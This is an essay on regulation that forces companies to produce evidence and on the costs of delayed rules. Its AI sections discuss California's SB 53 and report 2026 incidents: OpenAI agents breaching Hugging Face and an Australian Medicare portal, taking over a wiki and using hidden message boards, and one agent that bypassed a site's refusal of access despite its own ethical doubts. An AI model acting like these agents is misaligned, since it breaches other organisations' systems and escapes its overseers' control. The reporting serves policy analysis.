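Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a product that has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden defect. A test that would find the defect costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $5 million. If the public hears about the defect, the company loses $30 million in sales, even if it has already fixed the defect. If the company sells a defective product untested, it later pays an average of $15 million in compensation, much less than the harm to customers.

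With no rule, the company tests, because testing and fixing cost it $2 million on average (1 + 0.2 × 5) and not testing costs $3 million (0.2 × 15). It repairs any defect quietly, so a competitor whose product has the same defect learns nothing. If the law makes the company report every defect it knows about, then one time in five a company that tests also loses the sales. Testing now costs $8 million on average, so the company does better not to test.

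| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $3 million | Tests, and repairs quietly |
| Report known defects | $8 million | $3 million | Doesn't test |
| Test and report before sale | $8 million | $50 million in lost earnings | Tests and reports |

A duty to report can leave everyone knowing less, unless the law also requires companies to investigate their products. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyzed this problem formally in a 2012 paper and found that compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from investigating, because a company that is allowed to withhold bad results has less to fear from a test. The effect disappears if companies must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless.

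### Proof that a drug works

Until 1962, companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, but not that it worked. That year, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. Although the disaster was about safety, the effectiveness requirement changed medicine more.

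The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938. From 1966, panels of experts from the National Academy of Sciences reviewed them for the agency. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and had not decided on the other 167. "Not effective" meant that nobody had produced good evidence that the drug worked, so some of those drugs may have helped people. Doctors had prescribed the reviewed drugs for years without learning which ones worked, because a patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway. They needed controlled trials to find out, but few companies had a reason to pay for them before the law changed.

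Companies sometimes already had evidence against their own drugs. Upjohn sold Panalba, a popular pill that combined two antibiotics. The reviewers judged the combination ineffective, and in 1969 FDA inspectors found unpublished studies in Upjohn's files that counted against it. Upjohn went to court to keep the drug on the market and lost in 1970.

Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007) that drug regulation helps produce valuable, reliable information about what drugs do, a role people overlook when they treat it only as an obstacle to innovation. Markets supply too little of this information because trials are expensive, competitors can use the results, and doctors have reason to distrust a seller's claims. The FDA makes approval depend on trials and checks the results, which gives companies a reason to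 produce the information and doctors a reason to believe it. The incentive for companies is weaker after approval, because a company already selling a drug may lose more from a further study than it gains.

The public does not automatically see what companies tell a regulator. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. Yet 94 per cent of the published trials looked positive, because most of the others had not been published or had been published with a favourable slant. Doctors who relied on the journals therefore lacked knowledge that a rule had produced.

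Demanding proof from drug companies produced much more evidence than demanding it for cannabis, because the companies could run the trials and stood to make money if the results were good. Officials also wanted evidence about cannabis, but they made the research hard to do.

### Chemicals in the United States and Europe

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests on it. The act let companies go on selling about 62,000 existing chemicals unless the EPA intervened. To order tests on one, the EPA had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large amounts of it and exposed many people or much of the environment to it. The EPA also had to issue a formal regulation each time, which usually took years. By 2005 it had ordered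 tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

In 1998 the EPA reviewed the roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found no basic toxicity data in the public record for 43 per cent of them, and a full set for only 7 per cent. The Toxic Substances Control Act had passed 22 years earlier, so the public had learned very little by waiting.

Companies had some of the missing information. The Act required them to tell the EPA promptly about any evidence of a substantial risk, but many had not done so. In 1991 the agency offered lower penalties to companies that searched their files and submitted overdue reports, and it received more than 10,000. DuPont later agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld evidence about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The evidence included a 1981 finding that the chemical had passed from a pregnant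 worker to her baby.

In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, a law based on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and provide safety data, even if regulators do not suspect the chemical is harmful. Larger quantities require more tests.

| Law | What regulators must show before a company has to provide data | What happens without the data |
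|---|---|---|
| US, 1976 | A possible unreasonable risk, or large-scale production and exposure | The company can usually keep selling |
| EU, 2006 | Nothing, above one tonne a year | The company may not sell |
| US, 2016 reform | That they need the data for a review | Existing chemicals stay on sale, but new ones must wait for a decision |

By 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on the market, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. Many of the files were poor. Companies often compared a chemical with a similar one instead of testing it, and that year the European Chemicals Agency found that most of the files it checked lacked important information. The agency chooses files that seem weak, so the share of all files with such gaps was probably lower. The agency could still reject an incomplete file or demand more data, whereas American officials under the 1976 Act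 had no file for most chemicals.

Congress reformed the American law on chemicals in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must decide whether a new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before a company may make it. The law does not require a basic set of data on every existing chemical, even after the reform. The reform came 40 years after the original Act, so weak rules can be as hard to change as strict ones.

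### Crash reports for automated cars

In June 2021, when few robotaxis were on the road, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and robotaxi operators to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The order did not restrict robotaxis. It required reports on crashes that would happen anyway, so companies could not avoid producing evidence by declining to run a test.

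By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, but its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learned about a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla's higher count therefore doesn't show that its system was the most dangerous. NHTSA also didn't collect the miles driven with each system switched on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Several companies could report the same crash, and they could ask the agency to withhold their descriptions of it as confidential business information.

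The reports became much more useful where someone supplied the mileage. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combined its crash reports with 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, and estimated that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders could check its crashes against the reports. An information-forcing rule can expose a technology's harms, but it can also produce evidence that the technology is safer than people feared.

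The order also gave NHTSA a way to punish concealment. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

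An order is easier to amend than a statute, which makes it easier to improve but also easier to weaken. NHTSA had amended this one three times by 2025. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because a car was towed, and of automated-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. These changes cut paperwork and duplicate reports, but they didn't add mileage to the reports. Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the order altogether, and Tesla also opposed it.

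### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

The debate over regulating AI is partly about what "evidence-based policy" should mean. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the view that governments should regulate only after strong evidence of harm appears. They say the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable or have already happened. A legislature that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

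"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. It lists 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and finds that all seven jurisdictions it examines, including the EU, China and the United States, could do much more. Its comparison with the tobacco industry shows that a demand for evidence can be a tactic to delay regulation, but someone who makes the same demand about AI may simply be unsure about the risks. Also, unlike tobacco executives, several leaders of AI companies warn publicly about their own products.

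Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more sympathetic to the phrase but make much the same recommendations. They think policy should both rest on evidence and help generate it, so they treat disagreement among experts as a reason to speed up research. Their proposals include more testing before release, monitoring for harm after release, more openness about safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers.

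The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". The second edition, from February 2026, says AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma but emphasizes how slowly the evidence arrives.

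Information-forcing rules ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner. They do not determine what a government should do about a serious danger in the meantime, and people who agree on all 15 goals can still disagree about whether to pause.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has come closest to putting this approach into law for the most capable models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. All three also signed the article by Bommasani and colleagues, so the group's advice and the article are not independent support for the same idea.

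The group's June 2025 report recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would provide a check on those disclosures. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, then expanded another of his bills to follow these recommendations, as *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains. Newsom signed it as SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

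Under SB 53, large developers must publish the frameworks they use to manage catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only made developers explain whether and how they manage the risks. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. According to the law firm DWT (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is shorter if someone is in imminent danger.

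In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the first big incident, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, according to a summary the law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote soon after SB 53 passed. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that hack a company and injure nobody can easily fall outside the definition.

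A reporting rule can also cover the wrong incidents. Lawmakers don't have to know how dangerous a technology is to write one, but they have to define an incident, and in 2025 they mostly had physical injuries in mind. SB 1047 set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and its definition was broader in one respect because it included a model acting without a user's request. But the incident also had to make a critical harm demonstrably more likely, so it is unclear whether the vetoed bill would have covered the breach.

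The public does not yet know what companies have reported under SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but these will combine incidents and leave out names. That protects confidential information but will make the summaries much less useful to researchers who want to know how an accident happened.

Enforcement is also uncertain. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may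 have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make that accusation because SB 53 had turned the company's published promises into legal duties.

California began to revise its approach within a year of SB 53 taking effect. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models in training and testing (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In September, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

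The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and standards set by the state instead of by the companies. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. These two powers would restrict the technology directly, which goes well beyond making companies share what they know. The legislature has not yet adopted the recommendations.

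*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma and a first step towards later laws. It also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Dean Ball, who had supported SB 53, was on the report's advisory group. But the evidence that exposed the gap in SB 53 came from OpenAI's announcement and from outsiders, not from reports made under the law.

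### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI voluntarily set up a public page on its agents' misbehaviour, which listed 19 cases by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Some entries include details that officials might not have known to ask for. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site had refused it access. The agent questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct. Bengio has suggested that this kind of grading may have rewarded cheating in earlier training, making it more common. Other developers can check their own graders for the same fault.

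OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, and the company decides what to publish. It described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It announced the scheme after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

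OpenAI staff had also seen signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach, which the company announced on 21 July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the test could continue. An internal team had noticed the message board a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). What one team knew did not reach the people who could have acted on it, and a duty to report to the government would not by itself have fixed that.

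Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had also notified 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour. One case can affect several organisations, so that number does not show how many cases are missing from the public page. The public also cannot work out what share of test runs went wrong, because OpenAI has not published the total number of runs, and cannot compare companies that publish different information.

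The Australian case shows how the time was spent. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents that the government released to parliament, which give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
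| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian officials see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as SB 53 does, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, assuming it discovered the breach on 12 August. Most of the delay came before discovery, during the 54 days in which the company may not have known what its agent had done. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. A duty to monitor those runs as they happened could have saved more time than a strict reporting deadline. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement-learning and evaluation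 traffic.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Australia would probably not have learned of the breach in September without the company's email. The company disclosed the breach voluntarily, but late and to an inbox meant for tips from the public. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. A law could have named an official to receive such reports at any hour, which might have saved much of the last nine days.

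### Cost, useless reports and deliberate ignorance

Producing knowledge can be expensive. The median trial that supported an American drug approval in 2015 and 2016 cost about $19 million, and the first two rounds of REACH registrations cost industry more than €2 billion. Small companies are less able to pay this much, so a testing rule can drive them out of the market even if their products are safe. Incident reports are much cheaper because they cover only what has already gone wrong. A legislature that knows little about a technology can reasonably start by requiring reports, and require expensive tests only for products where a mistake would do great damage.

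A regulator can also collect more reports than it can use. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious transactions in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that raising the penalty for failing to report can leave officials knowing less, because banks protect themselves by reporting nearly everything, which makes the important cases harder to find. A broad definition of an AI incident would carry the same risk. AI agents break small rules all the time, so a company could comply by reporting every example and still give the state little useful information.

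Worse, companies may stop looking. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old logs. A rival that has never searched has nothing to disclose and may look safer, just as some carmakers looked safer than Tesla. The first response to disclosure has also been legal trouble. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face breach and has since served OpenAI with a subpoena, Duball reported. The public may well need that investigation, but other companies will have noticed that the company being investigated is the one that disclosed. OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees over material they allegedly shared with independent evaluators. It said they had mishandled confidential information. SB 53 protects staff who take certain warnings to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not list sharing material with outside evaluators as a protected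 disclosure.

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send these reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot files within ten days and the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports. Offering AI companies the same leniency would be riskier. Investigators will usually find out about a plane crash whether or not the pilot reports it, but Australian officials did not notice the Medicare breach for 84 days, and then only because OpenAI had told them. A lenient regulator would also need its own access to AI companies' logs, or it could not tell an honest company from one that had stopped looking for problems.

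## What delay costs: late rules and late technologies

While a government waits for better evidence about a technology, it can either let the technology spread, along with any harm it causes, or restrict it and forgo the benefits. Critics of early rules tend to count only the forgone benefits, while advocates tend to count only the harm. A fair comparison includes both, excludes losses that would have happened anyway, and accounts for anything people learned during the delay.

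### How leaded petrol became hard to remove

In 1923 an Ohio filling station sold the first petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated the danger to the public. That month the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

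The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel, and concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It added that wider use over many years might cause less obvious disease, and asked for the research to continue. The government did not pay for that research, and for the next four decades most of it came from scientists funded by the industry.

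During those decades leaded petrol became harder to give up, because more and more people would have had to change something expensive or familiar. By 1936 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Carmakers designed more powerful engines that needed it, refiners built their plants around it, and the number of motor vehicles in the country grew from about 20 million in 1925 to more than 100 million in 1970. The industry also gained political influence because it employed many of the experts whom officials consulted.

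In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural. In 1973 the EPA ordered filling stations to stock unleaded petrol and set the first limits on lead in other petrol. Lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install, which gave part of the industry its own reason to want lead removed. The additive's makers sued and lost in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. The United States had removed nearly all the lead from its petrol by 1986, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

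Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person in the country. The figure is approximate because they had to infer exposure before 1976 from petrol consumption.

How much of this loss can be blamed on late regulation depends on when the delay is taken to begin. The first federal limits came 48 years after Henderson's warning, but only eight years after Patterson's paper. Nobody in 1925 had good evidence about low doses, and the best-known study linking them to lower IQ in children appeared in 1979, after the limits. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames late action in such cases partly on companies that feared short-term costs, and partly on scientists who wait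 for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Both explanations fit leaded petrol. The cheapest early measure would have been the continuing research that the committee asked for, which the government could have paid for without banning anything.

### Harms that multiply

Leaded petrol did its damage steadily, as each year of delay exposed another group of children. Kolt and colleagues worry about harms that multiply as a failure spreads from one connected system to the next. In such cases, they argue, the losses from waiting are often "multiplicative", while those from acting early are often "linear and additive". Delay can then do orders of magnitude more harm than early action. AI may be vulnerable to spreading failures because many products rely on the same few models and so share their faults, and because companies are connecting those products to one another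 and to essential services.

Suppose an AI agent used by many companies may have a fault. If the fault is real, it has already done $1 million of damage, and the total will double every week until somebody switches the agent off. Engineers need six weeks to find out whether the fault is real, and keeping the agent off costs $1 million a week. Switching it off now costs $6 million, plus the $1 million of existing damage if the fault is real. Waiting six weeks costs nothing if there is no fault, but $64 million if there is one. Switching the agent off now is better if the chance of a real fault is above about 10 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

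| Total damage from a real fault | Cost of switching off | Chance of a real fault above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every week | $1 million a week | 10% |
| Doubles for three weeks, then stops growing | $1 million a week | 86% |
| Grows by $1 million a week | $1 million a week | Never better |
| Doubles every week | $1 million in the first week, then doubles every week | Never better |

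The argument is therefore very strong in the first case and fails in the last two. It holds only if the damage keeps multiplying for as long as the investigation lasts and the measure stops the spread. A quicker investigation also weakens it. If the engineers needed only three weeks, the chance of a real fault would have to be above 43 per cent for acting first to be better.

The claim that the harm from early action grows linearly with time is most believable for short, reversible measures. Six weeks without a product probably does about six times as much harm as one week. Ten years without a technology may do far more than ten times as much harm as one year, because engineers would have built on each other's work. The argument therefore supports emergency powers and extra safeguards better than it supports long bans. Kolt and colleagues themselves say the case for precaution depends on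 how closely AI systems are connected to other systems, and they leave it to later research to work this out for particular settings. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 showed that failures can spread from one company to another, but no case disclosed so far shows damage doubling from week to week.

### Laws written after a crisis

Another argument against waiting is that legislators will write the rule in a hurry after an accident. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is a well-known example. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, and about ten weeks later Parliament passed a law banning four types of dog, which the authorities identify mainly by their appearance. The law is still in force, although the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018.

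But laws passed after a disaster are not always hasty. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and that requirement has lasted. Congress had been debating a bill to strengthen the drug laws since 1933, so legislators had already done much of the drafting when the disaster persuaded enough of them to vote for reform. This suggests that the danger comes from having no well-prepared proposal when a crisis arrives.

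AI politics in the autumn of 2026 gives some support to the fear that governments will regulate too hastily. Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans in California less than three months after the Hugging Face breach. Opinion was also heated. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compared the fear of AI with the reaction to the pandemic. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, said that the sooner governments regulated AI, the better.

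The stronger evidence from those months supports the opposite view. At the end of September, Parekh (2026) found in *AI*, a newsletter post on governments' responses, that they were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting", even though reports of AI incidents had risen sharply. In December, Williams (2026) was still complaining in *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence* that the United States was doing too little. Both are opinion pieces, but they are consistent with the slow pace in California, where the legislature has yet to adopt the recommendations that followed Newsom's order.

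The autumn of 2026 was a weak test, however, because the accidents did little visible damage and killed nobody. A disaster with many deaths might still produce a rushed law. California's legislators would at least have SB 53 to amend and a set of detailed recommendations to work from.

### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

Sometimes an early rule sets a limit before the technology can reach it. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Oldham in 1978. IVF leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* recounts that advances in this field led the British government to set up a committee of inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock.

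The Warnock report of 1984 recommended that a licensing authority should control all research on human embryos, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days should be a crime. A groove called the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about that age, which is also about the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. The committee set the limit in days, rather than by a description of the embryo, because everyone could count days. Three of the committee's 16 members wanted no embryo research at all.

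Many members of Parliament agreed with those three. In February 1985 a private member's bill that would have ended most embryo research won its first major vote by 238 to 66, and failed only because Parliament ran out of time to pass it. Scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year. In April 1990 the House of Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act wrote the 14-day limit into law.

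The limit initially prevented almost nothing, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016, 26 years after the Act, two teams reported keeping embryos alive for 12 to 13 days.

The Act's other rules affected research from the start. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), scientists need a licence and must show that their project serves one of eight purposes, such as understanding miscarriage or treating infertility. Nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman, and growing one past the limit can lead to ten years in prison. Patients donated an estimated 108,000 embryos to research under these rules between 1990 and 2019. The Council's review of British research found 121 published studies that used donated embryos and three that used embryos created for research. British scientists also used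 licensed research to develop a way to prevent some inherited mitochondrial diseases, and in 2025 they reported the first eight babies born after the treatment.

The limit probably helped make this research possible. The realistic alternative in 1985 was a ban, and in Germany a 1990 law forbade research harmful to embryos. British scientists could promise to stop at a clear line, and a regulator could check that they did. Nobody can show that this promise won the vote, since scientists also campaigned hard and could point to new ways of avoiding inherited disease. But a moratorium or a vague law would have given wavering politicians less to support.

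Since 2016 the 14-day limit on growing human embryos has probably held some research back, though how much is hard to determine. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports such research, says the limit deters scientists from projects that even approach 14 days. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no study that had grown human embryos past 14 days, even in countries that might allow it. Technical difficulty may not fully explain this, since scientists have grown monkey embryos to about 27 days. Researchers abroad may have kept to the British limit voluntarily. Participants in a workshop the Council held after the two 2016 papers saw great potential in longer studies but no particular reason to expect rapid progress, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

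A shortage of embryos may have held the field back more. Donations for research fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. One suggested reason is that scientists switched to stem cells, but the consent rules may also have contributed. Donors must agree to a named project, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the total, actively recruit them.

The regulator, the HFEA, has recommended extending the 14-day limit and proposed 28 days. Its chief executive acknowledged in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that some people oppose all embryo research and others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study the closing of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Scientists would have to justify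 a time limit for each project that goes beyond 14 days, and the regulator would enforce it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, criticised the proposal to extend the limit. She points out that the limit restricted scientists very little at first, and that they called for an extension once they could reach it. She suspects it was only ever a symbol of what the public would accept. She also thinks supporters of an extension are relying on promises from the scientists who would gain most from it, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated.

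Smajdor's history helps explain why the early rule worked. A limit that nobody can yet reach hardly hinders researchers, and in this case a new regulator had 26 years of practice before the limit began to hinder them. The limit may look less attractive once it does, and the legislature then has to decide whether to move it. The embryo limit was also a moral line rather than a forecast of danger, so it could not prove mistaken the way a safety rule can. An AI law could similarly forbid something developers cannot yet do, but they might be able to do it within months.

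The limit also shows a problem with basing a rule on a measurable feature. Scientists can now build structures from stem cells that resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. No specific British law covers them, although they raise some of the same moral questions.

### Faster drug approval

Delaying a useful technology can also lead to deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Over the next decade the typical review time roughly halved. The fees let officials read the evidence faster without requiring less of it, so the earlier delay is an unusually clear example of one that taught people little.

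Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They used drug sales to calculate what earlier access was worth to patients and companies, then converted this sum into life-years. They also found that faster review had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, even if it was to blame for all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe.

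Philipson's estimate assumes that what people and insurers pay for a drug reflects how much it helps, which is doubtful when evidence about the drug is poor. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers had rushed. FDA officials disputed their data. If Carpenter is right, the gain from speed is smaller than Philipson's figures suggest, but the uncounted harm would have to be large to cancel it.

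These figures do not show that the FDA should require fewer trials. Requiring fewer would lose far more knowledge than reviewing the same trials faster.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists had a prototype by 1999, but more than a decade later no country had approved the rice for farmers to grow.

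Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what this delay had cost India. They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, and compared that with a start in 2012. They took the health benefits from earlier research, using a pessimistic scenario in which the rice would prevent only about a tenth of the harm from vitamin A deficiency. The ten-year delay cost India at least 1.4 million years of healthy life. (They discounted later years by 3 per cent a year. Without discounting, the loss is 2.0 million.)

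Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a cost the Indian government must have feared from the rice to justify waiting. In their model, the government sees an even chance that the rice has an irreversible cost and expects to find out in about ten years. Because waiting has option value, the government will wait even if the feared cost is smaller than the expected benefits. On these assumptions, the feared cost would have to be at least $1.7 billion. They treat this figure as a measure of the opponents' power.

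That interpretation is the weakest part of their argument. They infer the government's fear from the delay itself, so anything that held the rice back, including problems with the plant, will look like the influence of its opponents. The plant did have problems. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders had still not produced a version that grew well enough for farmers. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that when they bred one leading version into a popular local rice, the plants were stunted and yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

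The result therefore depends heavily on when a good variety could have been ready. If one could have been ready in 2007, the regulatory delay was five years, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 760,000 life-years. If none could have been ready by 2012, regulation caused no loss in that decade, unless the rules slowed the breeding itself. They may well have, because breeders needed permission for field trials and regulators preferred versions without certain marker genes, which took time to remove.

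Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to their critics and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow the rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. The loss from over-regulation may be very large, but Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate cannot separate the delay caused by regulation from the time breeders needed anyway. Estimates of the harm from late rules have the same weakness when they count from the earliest warning. Bostrom's model avoids this weakness only by assuming a date at which people could launch superintelligence, then counting the deaths during any further delay.

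### How often each error happens

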